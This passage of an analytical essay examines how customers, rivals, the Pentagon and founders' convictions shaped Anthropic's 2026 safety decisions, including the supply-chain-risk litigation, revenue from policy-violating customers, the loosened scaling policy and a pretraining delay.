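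The department argues that a military can't depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) supports this view. The department's defenders can add that "any lawful use" still leaves the law in force, and that elected officials, rather than a company's executives, should decide what soldiers may do. If each supplier could add its own rules, a commander might not know whether a tool will work in an emergency.

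Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. AI could also combine scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, so a promise to use AI lawfully offered less protection than it seemed to. The weapons argument is about accuracy, so it is odd that a buyer rejected it, but the department wanted to judge for itself when a model was reliable enough.

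The courts have so far ruled both ways. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that use of Claude in its systems by the department or its contractors created a security risk covered by the law.

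On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

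Other labs responded differently to military demand. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its executives cited global competition. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department shortly after Anthropic's refusal. It accepted wording that allowed lawful uses, but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits resemble Anthropic's, which could be a small example of a race to the top. But Anthropic had refused the kind of wording OpenAI accepted, so the department could replace a supplier that rejected its terms.

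Other customers didn't visibly punish Anthropic, whose revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter after the designation. Some may have admired the refusal, but most probably bought Claude to write code. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

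Anthropic's convictions explain the refusal better than customer demand does, since no known customer had asked for it. Ben Thompson's argument about talent is a more commercial explanation. If researchers join Anthropic because they believe in its mission, the company could have lost some of the people who build its models by giving in to Hegseth.

### Revenue from customers who break the rules

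A lab also has to decide how strictly to police its existing customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

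The estimate doesn't show how much Anthropic earned from dangerous customers. Usage policies prohibit harmful activities such as writing malware, but a company can also break commercial terms by using Claude to build a competing model. Anthropic said stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, but it gave no date or amount and didn't predict that it would lose all this revenue.

Even so, the estimate suggests what strict enforcement might cost. If the share was the same in the third quarter, these customers paid between about $850 million and $1.2 billion, more than Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. Removing them all would have made that loss much larger unless costs also fell. Law-abiding customers have little reason to press Anthropic to remove them. A bank doesn't obviously benefit when Anthropic cuts off a fraudster on the other side of the world, and stricter enforcement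 may require the bank to prove its own identity more often.

Anthropic enforces its rules. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition lists 1.45 million for the previous six months. More people were using Claude in 2026, and one person can open many accounts, so the increase doesn't prove that enforcement became stricter. Banning a million free accounts may cost Anthropic less than banning one business that spends $10 million a year. Revenue lost through enforcement would therefore better measure how much Anthropic will give up for safety.

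### Loosening a promise and slowing down

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to include a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends partly on what rivals do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead.

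Competition with rivals, the reason Anthropic gave for changing its scaling policy, is still the most convincing explanation. Khlaaf's "open for business" reading, published by the AI Now Institute, fits the commercial pressure on the company, but no customer is known to have asked for the change. The old promise affected customers mainly because it could delay the next model. Government pressure is a less convincing explanation. Although Hegseth's ultimatum came the same week, he was demanding freedom to use existing models, and the scaling policy was mostly about developing new ones.

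OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. By 2026, both companies' policies made some safeguards depend on competitors' behaviour. That is closer to a race to the bottom than to the race to the top that Amodei credits Anthropic's original policy with starting, although each company could argue that a promise it was sure to break would be even less useful.

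In November, however, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

These steps surprised some close readers of Anthropic's prospectus, which warned, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that helps to improve itself. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did slow down on its own, though only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

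The convictions of Amodei and the other founders are the most likely explanation for the delay. Customers and rivals explain it poorly, since customers generally want better models sooner and a competitor gains when Anthropic waits. The founders also have unusual freedom to act on their beliefs. Anthropic says a company they control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the planned share sale. The low cost of waiting must have helped too, because computers that aren't pretraining a new model can serve paying customers at a time when Anthropic is spending heavily on short-term computing. A company preparing to sell shares also has a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster.

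Customers may have contributed indirectly to the pause on releases. With its existing filters, Anthropic could either block many harmless requests and annoy customers, or block fewer and let more attackers through. Better filters would make that choice easier, so customers' dislike of over-refusal can give a lab more reason to wait for them, even though customers would rather have the model now.

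OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025, when it postponed its first open-weight language model in years. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and its developer can't recall it after release. Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, and the company released the model in August. OpenAI stood to earn little directly from a free model, so this delay also cost it little revenue. Both cases show that labs will accept short delays for the public's benefit, but not what a lab would do if waiting meant losing its largest customers to a rival.

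### What would show buyers paying for public safety

The clearest evidence that buyers ask for more than their own protection would be a contract in which a business required something that protected only outsiders. For example, a law firm could refuse to renew unless independent experts had tested whether the lab's next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A demand for better protection of client files wouldn't count, even if the firm called it safety. Several contracts that protected outsiders would be stronger evidence if the lab had changed its testing to satisfy them before any law required it to.

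Buyers could also pay a premium. If each of Anthropic's roughly 1,900 customers that spend more than $1 million a year paid 1% extra for outside testing, they would raise at least $19 million a year, enough for a substantial team of specialists. A researcher could find out whether they would pay by offering real buyers a series of choices between two contracts. The contracts would vary in price, error rate, data terms and whether they included outside testing. The buyers' choices would show how much extra they would pay for the testing alone. At least some of the offers would need to be binding, because executives may overstate in a survey what their company would pay.

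Buyers would also need better information about harm to others. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. For instance, the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti, a business school dean, wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and keeps a register of 103 AI risks that could help fill it. If every lab published such a statement in the same format, a buyer who wanted to pay for public safety could at least compare the labs.

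Customers who valued Anthropic's old safety promise could have left when the company weakened its safety policy in February, but its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Some may have left over the change without a visible effect on total revenue, because new customers were arriving so quickly. To find them, researchers would need to ask companies that stopped or reduced their spending after February why they did so, and check the answers against what they bought next. A company that says it left over the broken promise but then chose the cheapest model available probably had other reasons too.
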